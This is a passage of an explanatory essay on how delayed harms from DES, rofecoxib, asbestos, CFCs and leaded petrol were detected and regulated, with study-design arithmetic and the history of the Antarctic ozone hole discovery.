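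In 1971 Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer published a study of the eight patients. For each patient, they found four healthy women born in the same hospital within five days of her, and they asked all 40 mothers about their pregnancies. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 control mothers had. If DES were unrelated to the cancer, the chance that all seven mothers who took it had daughters among the eight patients would be about 1 in 2.3 million.

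In a case-control study like this one, researchers start with people who are ill and look back at what they were exposed to. This design suits rare harms. Later estimates put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 for daughters exposed in the womb. By the rule of three, researchers who started with exposed daughters would have had to follow about 3,000 of them for two decades to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one case.

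The design could not shorten the latency, though. No one could detect the cancer until the daughters reached their teens or twenties, so researchers linked it to DES about 25 years after doctors began using the drug widely in pregnancy. In November 1971 the FDA told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women.

DES also caused infertility, which affected far more of the exposed daughters than the cancer did but took longer to measure. In 2011 Robert Hoover and colleagues reported on more than 4,600 exposed daughters and about 1,900 unexposed women. By age 45, 33% of the exposed women had experienced infertility, compared with 15.5% of the others. Because many women have trouble conceiving, a doctor who saw a patient with this problem had no reason to ask what her mother had taken thirty years earlier.

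### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

In May 1999, Merck began selling rofecoxib in the United States as Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. Many users were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw a user have one could easily attribute it to age. Individual case reports, which had helped reveal thalidomide's harms, were therefore of little use.

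The harm was partly foreseen. In 1999 pharmacologists at the University of Pennsylvania reported that drugs of this type suppress prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots, and suggested that they might pose a risk to the heart. Merck's trial followed in 2000, comparing rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. In the rofecoxib group 0.4% had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% in the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Because no group took a placebo, the trial alone could not show whether it did, or whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks.

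A trial with a placebo group settled the question four years later, although Merck was running it to find out whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the bowel from coming back. Among about 1,300 patients on the drug, 46 (about 3.6%) had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a clot, compared with 26 (about 2.0%) among about as many on placebo. Detecting such a difference reliably takes some 1,700 people per group by the formula above, so the trial could easily have missed the effect.

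Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, a little over five years after its launch. Because the withdrawal was voluntary, the case has no date for control. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate applies the risks found in studies to everyone who took the drug, so it is much less certain than the finding that the drug was harmful. Even the low end is many times the number of children whom thalidomide injured. Five years is a short time for a harm of this kind, and it would have taken longer if Merck had not randomly assigned thousands of people to take the drug or something else.

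### Asbestos

Asbestos causes several diseases that differ in both latency and background rate. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's first *Late lessons* volume, dates the start of white asbestos mining at Thetford, Canada, to 1879. Lucy Deane warned about the dust 19 years later. In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs, who told him that the nine others in his workroom had all died at about thirty. Murray told a government inquiry about this in 1906, adding that factories now took more trouble to keep down the dust. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

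In the first health study of asbestos workers, published in 1930, medical inspector E. R. A. Merewether and factory inspector C. W. Price examined 363 workers. Of those with at least 20 years in the job, 66% had asbestosis, while nobody with less than four years had it. A survey of only these newer workers would have found no asbestosis. The study led to dust regulations in 1931, so the control lag for asbestosis, counted from Deane's report, was 33 years. Enforcement was weak, with only two prosecutions by 1968.

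The effect of asbestos on lung cancer became harder to isolate as smoking raised the rate of the disease in everybody. German authorities accepted in 1938, when lung cancer was still uncommon, that asbestos caused it, and they made it an industrial disease eligible for compensation in 1943. In Britain, Richard Doll reported in 1955 that men with 20 or more years of exposure had ten times the expected rate. By then smoking was already driving up the background rate, and the British government waited another 30 years to pay compensation. According to a 1979 study that Gee and Greenberg cite, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50, so it makes little sense to attribute an exposed smoker's cancer to just one of them.

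Mesothelioma has a very low background rate, so a small series of cases was enough to raise the alarm, as with DES. In a study published in 1960, J. C. Wagner and his colleagues in South Africa talked to the families and workmates of 47 patients and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. For some patients, the only contact was playing on waste dumps as children. But the average latency was about 40 years, and 81 years passed after the Thetford mine opened before anyone convincingly attributed the cancer to asbestos.

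Long latency also gives a product's defenders an argument that critics cannot answer at the time. Gee and Greenberg call it the "latency lacuna". Suppose a study in 1955 finds cancer in people who inhaled dust in the 1930s. The factory's owners can reply that they have cleaned up since then, so the result doesn't apply to present conditions. Researchers have to wait until the 1970s or later to test that claim, and by then the factory has improved again and the owners can give the same reply. Murray's remark to the 1906 inquiry was an early version. The argument is not always wrong, since less dust usually means less disease, but when the owners make it there is no evidence yet on how much risk remains.

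Britain banned all forms of asbestos in 1998–99, at about the same time as the European Union. The Netherlands had banned it in 1993. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, by which time most experts had accepted the evidence linking asbestos to mesothelioma, would have prevented about 34,000 more cases of disease.

*Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace regulator, shows how long the effect lasts. Industrial use of asbestos was heaviest between 1950 and 1980, but mesothelioma killed about 2,500 people a year in the 2010s, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1970s. Deaths have since begun to fall, to 2,146 in 2024 according to Weightmans' *Mesothelioma deaths continue to fall*.

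The United States took longer to reach a ban. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prohibited most uses of asbestos in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down most of that rule in 1991, leaving bans only on a few products and on new uses. EPA's *Risk Management for Asbestos, Part 1* describes a second rule, from March 2024, that bans the remaining uses of white asbestos, the only type that American companies still imported. The rule bans most sheet gaskets after two years, but it gives some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert and allows one nuclear site to use asbestos gaskets through 2037.

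The agency considered reopening the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea. On 19 November 2026 the same appeals court dismissed every challenge because no challenger had shown standing to sue, as Judge Kurt Engelhardt explained in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). So the ban remains in force, although the court did not rule on whether it was justified.

Firefighters' unions and public health groups wanted the 2024 rule to go further. One union local cited data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the general rate. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, reports that the court considered the increased risk too speculative to count as an injury. That standard is hard to meet in time because mesothelioma takes decades to appear, and people who can prove an injury already have the disease. The rule also does not cover asbestos in existing buildings. The EPA has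 found that this asbestos presents an unreasonable risk and has said it will propose a separate rule.

### Whether distinctive reactions come to light faster

If thalidomide is typical, drug regulators ought to hear about striking and serious reactions sooner than about ordinary ones. To ensure this, the European Medicines Agency keeps a list of 62 "designated medical events", such as acute liver failure, which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. Regulators are supposed to prioritize reports of these events even when the statistical evidence is weak.

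In 2024, drug-safety researchers tested whether the list was having that effect. They examined 4,520 signals, or published suggestions that a medicine might cause some reaction, that regulators and others had issued between 1986 and 2020. Of these, 919 concerned events on the list. The researchers looked up when the first matching report had reached VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions. The median time from that report to the published signal was nine or ten years, both for listed events and for all others.

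The evidence behind the signals differed slightly, with a median of 15 reports for listed events and 20 for others, although the usual minimum for a signal is three. The quality of the reports mattered more. When reports were well documented, with details such as the dose, the patient's age and the time until symptoms began, the median wait was two years for listed events and three for others, compared with ten years for both when documentation was average or poor. Better documentation may not fully explain the shorter waits, because doctors may write fuller reports when a case is already clear.

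This is consistent with the arithmetic of detection, because the list selects events by seriousness, not by how many times more common a particular drug makes them. Liver failure has many causes besides medicines, whereas phocomelia was conspicuous because it had hardly any other cause. The sample also includes only reactions for which a signal was eventually published, so it omits those that everyone missed. Counting from the first report leaves out the years before any doctor made the connection. The study does show that seriousness alone does not get a reaction noticed quickly.

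The number of people exposed also seems to matter. Doernberg, Wallach, Jeffery and colleagues (2025), in *Postmarket drug safety-related actions*, followed new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. AJMC, a health-care news outlet, reports that among those approved after a 2008 change in the law, drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to receive a first safety action. These drugs have few users, so enough cases take years to accumulate. They might also be safer, or regulators might tolerate more risk when patients have no alternative, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Drugs that required further studies after approval received a first action in about a third of the time.

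### What large numbers cannot fix

A bigger study reduces chance error but does not correct a flawed comparison, which was a problem in several of the cases above.

Some harms are hard to detect because there is *no unexposed group* to compare against. HSE estimates that only about a third of the mesotheliomas that British women developed in the 2000s came from their own work or from living with an asbestos worker. Many of the rest probably came from the buildings where people lived, studied and worked, so comparing asbestos workers with the general public means comparing heavy exposure with lighter exposure. Suppose a product doubles a risk from 1% to 2%, but half of the supposedly unexposed group has used it too. That group's rate is then 1.5%, and a study needs about 10,800 people per group to detect the difference, instead of 2,300. If everyone has had the same exposure, comparing groups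 cannot reveal the harm, however large the study. Leaded petrol came close to this, because almost every child breathed the exhaust, and parents could not notice a loss of a few IQ points.

A comparison can also mislead if it leaves out the people who were harmed. Merewether and Price examined only people who still worked in the factories, so they missed those who had left because they were ill. Deane had noticed this problem in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who appear to thrive. In the 1980s British asbestos workers still cited the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party as evidence that the job was safe, and surveying more of those pensioners would only have made this wrong conclusion look more certain.

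In other cases there is *no record of exposure*. Grünenthal's distributors gave doctors free packets of thalidomide to hand out, and Vargesson writes that nobody will ever know how many women received the drug. Without that number, researchers cannot calculate the risk to a pregnant woman who took it. In the United States, an asbestos manufacturer refused to let the physician Irving Selikoff see its records, so he used a trade union's. Through them he found insulation workers, who worked with asbestos products but did not make them. Of 392 with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later called it a "stupid mistake" that earlier researchers had mostly studied factories, where the dust was better controlled.

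The third gap is an *outcome nobody measures*. Doctors identified thalidomide's victims mainly by their limbs, eyes and ears. The drug also damaged hearts, kidneys and intestines, but these defects may not be visible at birth. Vargesson notes that their true frequency is unknown. Many affected pregnancies probably ended in miscarriage, which few people would have connected with a sleeping pill. If thalidomide had caused miscarriages and heart defects but no limb defects, it would have killed many of the same babies, and Lenz would have had no unusual births to investigate.

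## How damage to the ozone layer was predicted, measured and acted on

Chemists predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer eleven years before anyone showed the loss, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to limit CFCs. Nobody could have discovered the loss the way Lenz discovered the harm from thalidomide, because most of the ozone layer lies 10 to 50 kilometres above the ground, its thickness changes with the season and the weather, and the skin cancers that extra ultraviolet light would cause are already common.

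### A safe gas that stayed in the air

In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist who worked for General Motors, and his colleagues made a CFC for refrigerators. The refrigerants of the time could burn, corrode metal or poison people, and some leaks were fatal. The new gas did not burn, was barely toxic and reacted with almost nothing. The chemical company Du Pont launched it as Freon in the early 1930s, and Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* reports that it had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938. CFCs also worked well as propellants, and by 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion spray cans a year that used them. Nobody could track where the gas went after it escaped from refrigerators and cans.

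James Lovelock, a British inventor, made that possible with the electron capture detector. A gas chromatograph first separates an air sample into its components, which flow one after another through a small chamber. In the chamber, a radioactive source frees electrons from the gas carrying the sample, producing a steady current. CFCs and similar molecules capture electrons, so the current drops as they pass, and the size of the drop shows how much is present. According to the chemist Andrea Sella, Lovelock first encountered this effect as a nuisance while working on a different detector, when certain solvents inexplicably stopped its current.

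In the 1960s James Lovelock wanted to know whether the haze near his home in southern England was pollution, and he measured CFCs because only industry makes them. He was not looking for a hazard. He then found CFCs on the west coast of Ireland, in wind off the Atlantic. He applied for a grant to take the same measurements on a ship to Antarctica, but the referees did not believe that he could detect a few parts per trillion. After visiting him and seeing the equipment, the programme manager quietly got him an unfunded berth on the research ship *Shackleton*.

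On the 1971–72 voyage, Lovelock found CCl₃F, one of the two main CFCs, in every sample. The atmosphere contained roughly as much of it as industry had ever made. In his 1973 paper, he wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". This was a reasonable view of the danger of breathing such small amounts, but Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* notes that he later found the statement to be completely wrong.

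### The 1974 prediction

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, who specialized in radioactive tracers, wanted to know what eventually happens to such a long-lived gas. His sponsor, the US Atomic Energy Commission, let him take up the question in 1973 if he moved money from his existing work. Mario Molina, who had just joined the group, picked the question from several projects on offer. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls that neither of them had significant experience with atmospheric chemistry.

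They began with the processes that normally remove gases from the lower atmosphere. Coloured gases such as chlorine absorb visible sunlight and break apart. Rain washes out gases that dissolve easily, such as hydrogen chloride. Almost anything with a carbon–hydrogen bond oxidises. The inertness that made CCl₃F safe to use in kitchens also keeps it in the air, because none of these processes removes it. It is transparent to visible light, hardly dissolves in water and contains no hydrogen.

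Only ultraviolet light with a wavelength below about 220 nanometres breaks the molecule up, and oxygen and ozone keep that light away from the lower atmosphere. A CFC molecule has to drift up to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, before it meets any. Few molecules are that high at any one time, which is why Molina and Rowland calculated an average lifetime of 40 to 55 years for CCl₃F. (Measurements later put it at about 50.) There the light splits off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone:

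CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The last two reactions form a cycle that turns one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom, which might have formed ozone, into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat the cycle. Sometimes it reacts with methane instead and forms hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone, but at that height it is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year at the time.

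Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had discovered the cycle earlier in 1973, when they were thinking about chlorine from volcanoes and from the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Molina and Rowland connected it to spray cans and refrigerators, a far larger source of chlorine than rockets.

Their 1974 paper also showed that the damage would lag well behind the releases. The atmosphere then held about five years' worth of CFC production. If production stayed constant and the average molecule lasted 50 years, the amount in the air would rise to 50 years' worth, or ten times the 1974 level. With a lifetime of 150 years, the top of their range for the two main CFCs, it would reach thirty times that level. Even after a complete halt, the molecules already in the air would keep drifting upwards for decades.

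Part of the theory was easy to check. In 1975 two research groups sent empty containers up on balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amount of CCl₃F fell with height as Molina and Rowland had calculated, so CFCs were reaching the stratosphere and sunlight was breaking them up there. These measurements could not show whether ozone was declining.

The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway did not wait for that before restricting CFCs in aerosol sprays in the late 1970s. The American government proposed its ban in 1977 and issued the final rules in March 1978, so the control lag was four years, but the limits covered only one type of use in four countries. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists the ozone layer, tobacco and acid rain among the debates in which companies promoted biased science and argued that there was too little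 evidence to act.

### Halley's October readings

By the early 1980s the problem looked smaller and slower. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon reports in *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole* that the best models then predicted a loss of only 2–4% of the ozone layer by the end of the twenty-first century if CFC production continued at the same rate. Researchers expected to see the first signs about 40 kilometres up, and no model suggested that the poles were especially at risk. Some models simulated only a single column of air at 30° north. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) complained in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that people often accepted the results of these models as global estimates.

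The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at Halley, on the Antarctic coast, since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. It took these measurements to improve weather forecasts and test theories of how the atmosphere circulates. The observers used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a 1920s design that compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs and one that it barely affects. A reading of 300 Dobson units, about the global average, means that the ozone overhead would form a layer three millimetres thick at ground-level pressure and 0 °C.

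Jonathan Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977 as a physics graduate with no background in meteorology, and one of his jobs was to computerise a backlog of handwritten ozone readings. Newspapers were reporting that spray cans might destroy the ozone layer. Shanklin thought the theory was rubbish, he told Norton (1999) in *Jon Shanklin*. For an open day in 1983, he wanted to reassure visitors with a graph that showed no change. The graph showed little change over the year as a whole, but the October values were lower than they used to be.

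Joe Farman, the senior scientist, was not convinced at first. October readings depend on when the spring warming arrives, so a couple of low years might mean nothing. His earlier work had suggested looking for trends in the southern autumn, when ozone varies least from day to day. That was sensible advice for finding the kind of small, gradual change the models predicted, but it directed attention away from spring, when the real loss was occurring.

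The decline continued, and the team looked for faults in the instrument. Shanklin had taken a new spectrophotometer to Halley in the 1981–82 season and run it beside the old one for two weeks, and their readings matched. Regular checks with standard lamps showed no drift between spring and autumn. The pattern also persisted even though the observers changed every two years. In November 1984 Shanklin set out the evidence for his colleagues, and *Nature* published their paper in May 1985. The October ozone average at Halley had fallen from 300 to 320 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984.

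The paper suggested CFCs as the cause, partly because their concentration had risen as ozone fell. Shanklin later admitted that the team had adjusted the graph's axes to make the two curves match. Many other things rose during the 1970s, so the correlation alone was weak evidence.

The team thus detected the hole more than 50 years after deployment. For most of that time there was probably no hole, since the October readings at Halley stayed level into the early 1970s. The readings began to decline late in that decade, and the team published the decline within about eight years of its start.

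### The satellite readings that software flagged

NASA, the American space agency, had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978. People at NASA noticed the low Antarctic readings before the British paper appeared, according to *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017). Schmidt had looked for a reference for a popular story he had repeated himself, in which NASA's software discarded the readings as errors and nobody there noticed until the British paper led them to recheck the data. He found the story mostly true, except for when NASA noticed.

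The software calculated ozone from ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scatters back into space, using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, and the calculation became unreliable far outside that range, so the software flagged values below 180 as suspect but did not delete them. In a letter in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), Richard McPeters of NASA blames the story on a wrong answer given in a television interview by a colleague who was not directly involved in the processing.

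*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the fullest account from inside the team. Processing ran about nine months late because computers were slow and the data did not arrive over a digital link. The team reached the readings for October 1983 in June 1984 and soon saw a surge of flagged readings over Antarctica. They first suspected the instrument, which was well past its one-year design life. To check it, they looked up the published readings from the South Pole ground station, which were normal, at about 300 units.

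Those readings were wrong because the station's observers had used the wrong wavelengths. The Halley readings would have exposed the mistake, but the British did not send them to the world archive. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new readings directly to NASA, which agreed with the satellite's. That December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. The British paper came out three months before the conference.

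Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team, and Farman remembered events differently. In an oral history that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he said that the software had been flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking at it. He also thought that NASA knew about the British measurements by around January 1985. But the team submitted its summary in December 1984, which supports NASA's claim that it found the low values independently. Farman's complaint that nobody was looking does fit the months before June 1984, when the data had not yet been processed.

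The two groups nearly made contact much earlier. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops site, reporting ozone values of around 200 units and asking whether satellites could confirm them. The Wallops group worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there passed the question to the satellite team. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had also measured low ozone at the Syowa station in 1982. He reported it at a conference in 1984, but few people took notice, and Syowa's record was much patchier than Halley's.

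An even earlier sign of ozone loss may have been false. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls that in 1978 he plotted where the processing of satellite data from 1970–71 had failed. Failures caused by impossibly low ozone readings clustered over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed his plot for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion. Kleespies regards the cluster as an early sign of ozone destruction, but October ozone at Halley was still normal in 1970–71, and Bhartia and McPeters say it was unclear at the time whether such readings were real.

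The flags therefore delayed NASA by only months, and the bad South Pole readings and the processing backlog delayed the discovery more. Schmidt argues that if Farman's team had not published, somebody else soon would have. But the satellite data alone could not rule out the sun as the cause, because Nimbus-7 had been in orbit for less than one eleven-year solar cycle, while the Halley record covered more than two. That record almost ended in the early 1980s, when the Survey was looking for savings and considered stopping the ozone measurements, which never seemed to change.

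### The chemistry missing from the prediction

In 1985 chlorine was one of three explanations for the hole. Some scientists thought changes in the winds were bringing up air with less ozone, and others blamed nitrogen compounds that solar activity produces. Bowman (1986) argued from satellite data that changes in circulation had contributed to the decline. The chlorine theory was also incomplete, because there are few free oxygen atoms at the height where the ozone was disappearing, so the 1974 cycle hardly runs there. Farman's team had proposed a different mechanism, which turned out to be wrong.

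The answer involved clouds. In 1986 Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, set out to explain a spring loss of about 30% at Halley, and they proposed that chlorine becomes active on the surfaces of cloud particles. In the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds cuts the air over the continent off from warmer air. The temperature falls to about −80 °C, cold enough for thin clouds of ice and nitric acid to form in the stratosphere. By then most of the chlorine from CFCs is in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). On the cloud particles these react with each other:

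HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud, which removes the nitrogen that would otherwise turn active chlorine back into chlorine nitrate. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, and a second cycle begins that needs no free oxygen atoms:

2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Overall, the reactions turn two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen. The loss is fast because the winter clouds have already converted a large amount of chlorine into a form that reacts all at once when the spring sun returns.

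Molina and Rowland had acknowledged this gap in 1974, writing that their calculations covered only reactions between gases and that almost nothing was known about reactions of chlorine on particles. The models of the early 1980s still left such reactions out. These models had the right chemical and the right kind of damage, but they predicted the damage in the wrong part of the stratosphere and much later than it occurred. Their predictions also shaped the monitoring. When the ultraviolet instruments on Nimbus-7 began to degrade, an international panel judged them unfit to track the small changes that the models predicted, though they could still map a loss of a third or more.

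Expeditions then tested the competing explanations. In 1986 a group at the American McMurdo station measured ClO and a related compound at about 100 times their level elsewhere. The clearest evidence came from a research aircraft that flew from Chile into the polar air in 1987. On 23 August, a few days after the sun returned, ClO was high but ozone was about the same inside the ring of winds as outside it. By 16 September about two-thirds of the ozone inside had gone, and along the flight path ozone was low wherever ClO was high. A change in the winds would not explain why ozone disappeared over three weeks in the places with the most ClO, though it could have brought in air with little ozone.

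### How the treaty came about

In March 1985, two months before the Halley paper, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which called for research but set no binding limits. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987, by coincidence the same day as that flight. It began with a freeze on production and, according to Rowland, aimed for a 50% cut by the end of the century.

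People close to these events disagree about how much the hole influenced the signing. *Meet the scientist who discovered the hole in the ozone layer*, an article from the British research agency UKRI, presents the treaty as a direct result of the discovery. Bhartia and McPeters think the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing but helped people accept the phase-out later. Solomon remembers that policymakers reacted coolly at first because they did not want to disturb delicate negotiations until the science was clear. She credits the paper with the treaty's fast ratification and later amendments. The dates support a limited role, since the diplomacy had started before the discovery and the signatories did not wait for the aircraft results. But by 1987 satellite maps of the hole had been in the newspapers for almost two years, and the negotiators had certainly seen them.

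Thirteen years from first warning to global treaty is fairly quick, and the market for CFCs made quick action easier. A few chemical companies, with Du Pont the largest, made most of the world's supply, so governments could control the chemicals at a few factories instead of in millions of homes. After some resistance, the manufacturers were able and willing to make substitutes, which they could sell to the same customers. Shanklin has pointed out that nobody asked the public to change its way of life. People could keep their refrigerators, and the threat was easy to grasp because it could be shown as a hole on a map and was linked to cancer.

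The Protocol also required its members to meet regularly and reconsider the limits, so the first version did not have to be strict enough to solve the problem. New evidence soon gave them a reason to tighten the limits. In 1985 statistical analyses had found no significant loss of ozone over the populated north. Neil Harris and Rowland reanalysed the record from Arosa in Switzerland, which goes back to 1931, treating each calendar month separately. Ozone varies much more from year to year in some months than in others, and pooling them can hide a change that affects only part of the year. They found that several autumn and winter months had significantly less ozone after 1970 than before. An international panel then checked the 18 northern stations with at least 22 years of data and found that winter ozone had fallen at all of them.

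According to Rowland, these losses over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan, together with the proof from Antarctica, rapidly changed the attitudes of CFC producers and many users. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for the main industrial countries forward to the start of 1996 and extended the controls to other chemicals that destroy ozone. The CFCs already in the air will keep opening a hole over Antarctica each spring until at least the middle of this century.

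## Why lead in petrol and PFAS stayed in use after the warnings

A global treaty to limit CFCs came thirteen years after the first warning about them. Leaded petrol took much longer to end: public health experts warned about it within two years of its first sale in 1923, yet some drivers could still buy it in 2021. PFAS, the large class of persistent industrial chemicals that includes PFOS, went into large-scale production in the 1940s, and the European Union is still working on a limit for the whole class. Some people knew of the danger from lead and PFAS, or had good reason to suspect it, long before governments acted.

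### A cure for engine knock

A petrol engine gets more work out of each litre if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before the spark lights it. With the petrol of the 1920s, part of the compressed mixture tended to explode before the flame reached it. These explosions made a knocking sound, wasted power and could damage the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who later worked on CFCs, found that less than a teaspoon of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped the knocking. The commercial additive also contained a bromine compound, which reacted with the lead so that it left through the exhaust and entered the air instead of fouling the engine's valves.

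The first to die were workers who made the lead additive. In 1924 workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became violently ill. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that 80% of those affected had convulsions and five died. New York City banned leaded petrol. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive. In May 1925 the company suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in Washington.

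Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes the "one day trial" of leaded petrol, at which many experts warned of effects on health. They included Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton, the leading American specialist in industrial poisons. Robert Kehoe, a young physician working for the industry, replied that nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions rather than facts.

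The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, including drivers, garage workers and men who worked with lead in industry, and found no lead poisoning from ordinary use of the fuel. In January 1926 it concluded there were no good grounds for a ban. Even if all 252 men had used leaded petrol, finding no cases would have been compatible with a poisoning rate of up to about 1.2%, by the rule of three. The study included no children, and none of the men had been exposed to the fuel for more than about three years. Knowing its study was short, the committee warned that longer use might cause less obvious chronic disease and asked the government to keep investigating, but the government left the research to the industry.

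*ETHYL*, a history of the controversy (Kovarik, 2005), describes how the industry ignored early warnings and financed scientists willing to support it. Ethanol was among the other cures for knock, and Midgley had experimented with it, but General Motors could patent the use of tetraethyl lead and could not patent alcohol. From 1930 to 1976, about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

### Two views of normal lead

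Kehoe was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation from 1925 to 1958. He also ran the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which took money from the lead and car industries. According to *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of childhood lead poisoning, he dominated American research on lead until the mid-1960s. He argued that lead occurs naturally in food and soil, so everybody has some in the body and gets rid of it as fast as it comes in. He also claimed that lead does no harm below a threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood.

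Kehoe had measurements to support the first part. He found lead even in Mexican villagers who lived far from any factory, and took this as evidence that some lead in the body is natural. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they had been exposed too.

In the 1950s Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes in meteorites to find the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories to keep it out. He later found much more lead in seawater near the surface than in deep water. Because the two take centuries to mix, most of the surface lead had to be recent.

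In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He argued that the levels Kehoe called normal were only typical. Greenland ice gave him a record of past lead levels that no living population could provide. In 1969 he and his colleagues reported that snow from 1965 contained at least 200 times as much lead as ice from about 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) presents the two men as representing opposite sides of the struggle over lead. Patterson's work did not settle the dispute, because he had shown contamination and the industry could still ask who had been hurt by it.

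### Needleman's teeth

Doctors at the time recognised lead poisoning by its symptoms, such as abdominal pain and clumsiness. According to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, these typically appear at blood lead levels of 60 micrograms per decilitre or more. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, wanted to know whether lead had also harmed children without symptoms. Blood tests were of limited use because they mainly reflect recent exposure. Baby teeth could show earlier exposure because they store lead for years, and children shed them naturally.

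Needleman's team collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston and measured the lead in the dentine. Every child had some, so with no unexposed group available, the team compared children from the top and bottom tenths. After exclusions, the 58 children with high lead had an average IQ of 102.1, and the 100 with low lead averaged 106.6. The difference persisted after the team adjusted for factors such as the parents' education and the mother's IQ. Teachers who did not know the lead results also rated 2,146 children on behaviour such as distractibility, and the proportion with poor ratings rose steadily with the lead in their teeth.

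The study, published in 1979, was small for an effect of this size. IQ scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so detecting a gap of 4.5 points with 80% power takes about 175 children per group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 4.5² ≈ 174

Critics also attacked the adjustments and exclusions in Needleman's study. In 1983 an expert panel for the EPA concluded that his results neither supported nor refuted an effect of low lead levels. The agency accepted Needleman's finding after he reanalysed his data. In 1990 he and Constantine Gatsonis combined twelve later studies and found the same pattern.

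Even a small effect mattered, because almost every American child was exposed. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976–1980 in which 99.8% of children between six months and five years old had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre. American authorities now recommend intervention at 3.5.

### How the lead came out

The American phase-out of leaded petrol began six years before Needleman's paper, and was meant to protect catalytic converters as much as children. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in exhaust gases, which manufacturers planned to meet by fitting cars with these converters. The platinum inside a converter helps to turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water, but lead coats the platinum and ruins it. In January 1973 the EPA therefore ordered large filling stations to offer unleaded petrol, so that owners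 of the new cars could buy fuel that would not damage their converters.

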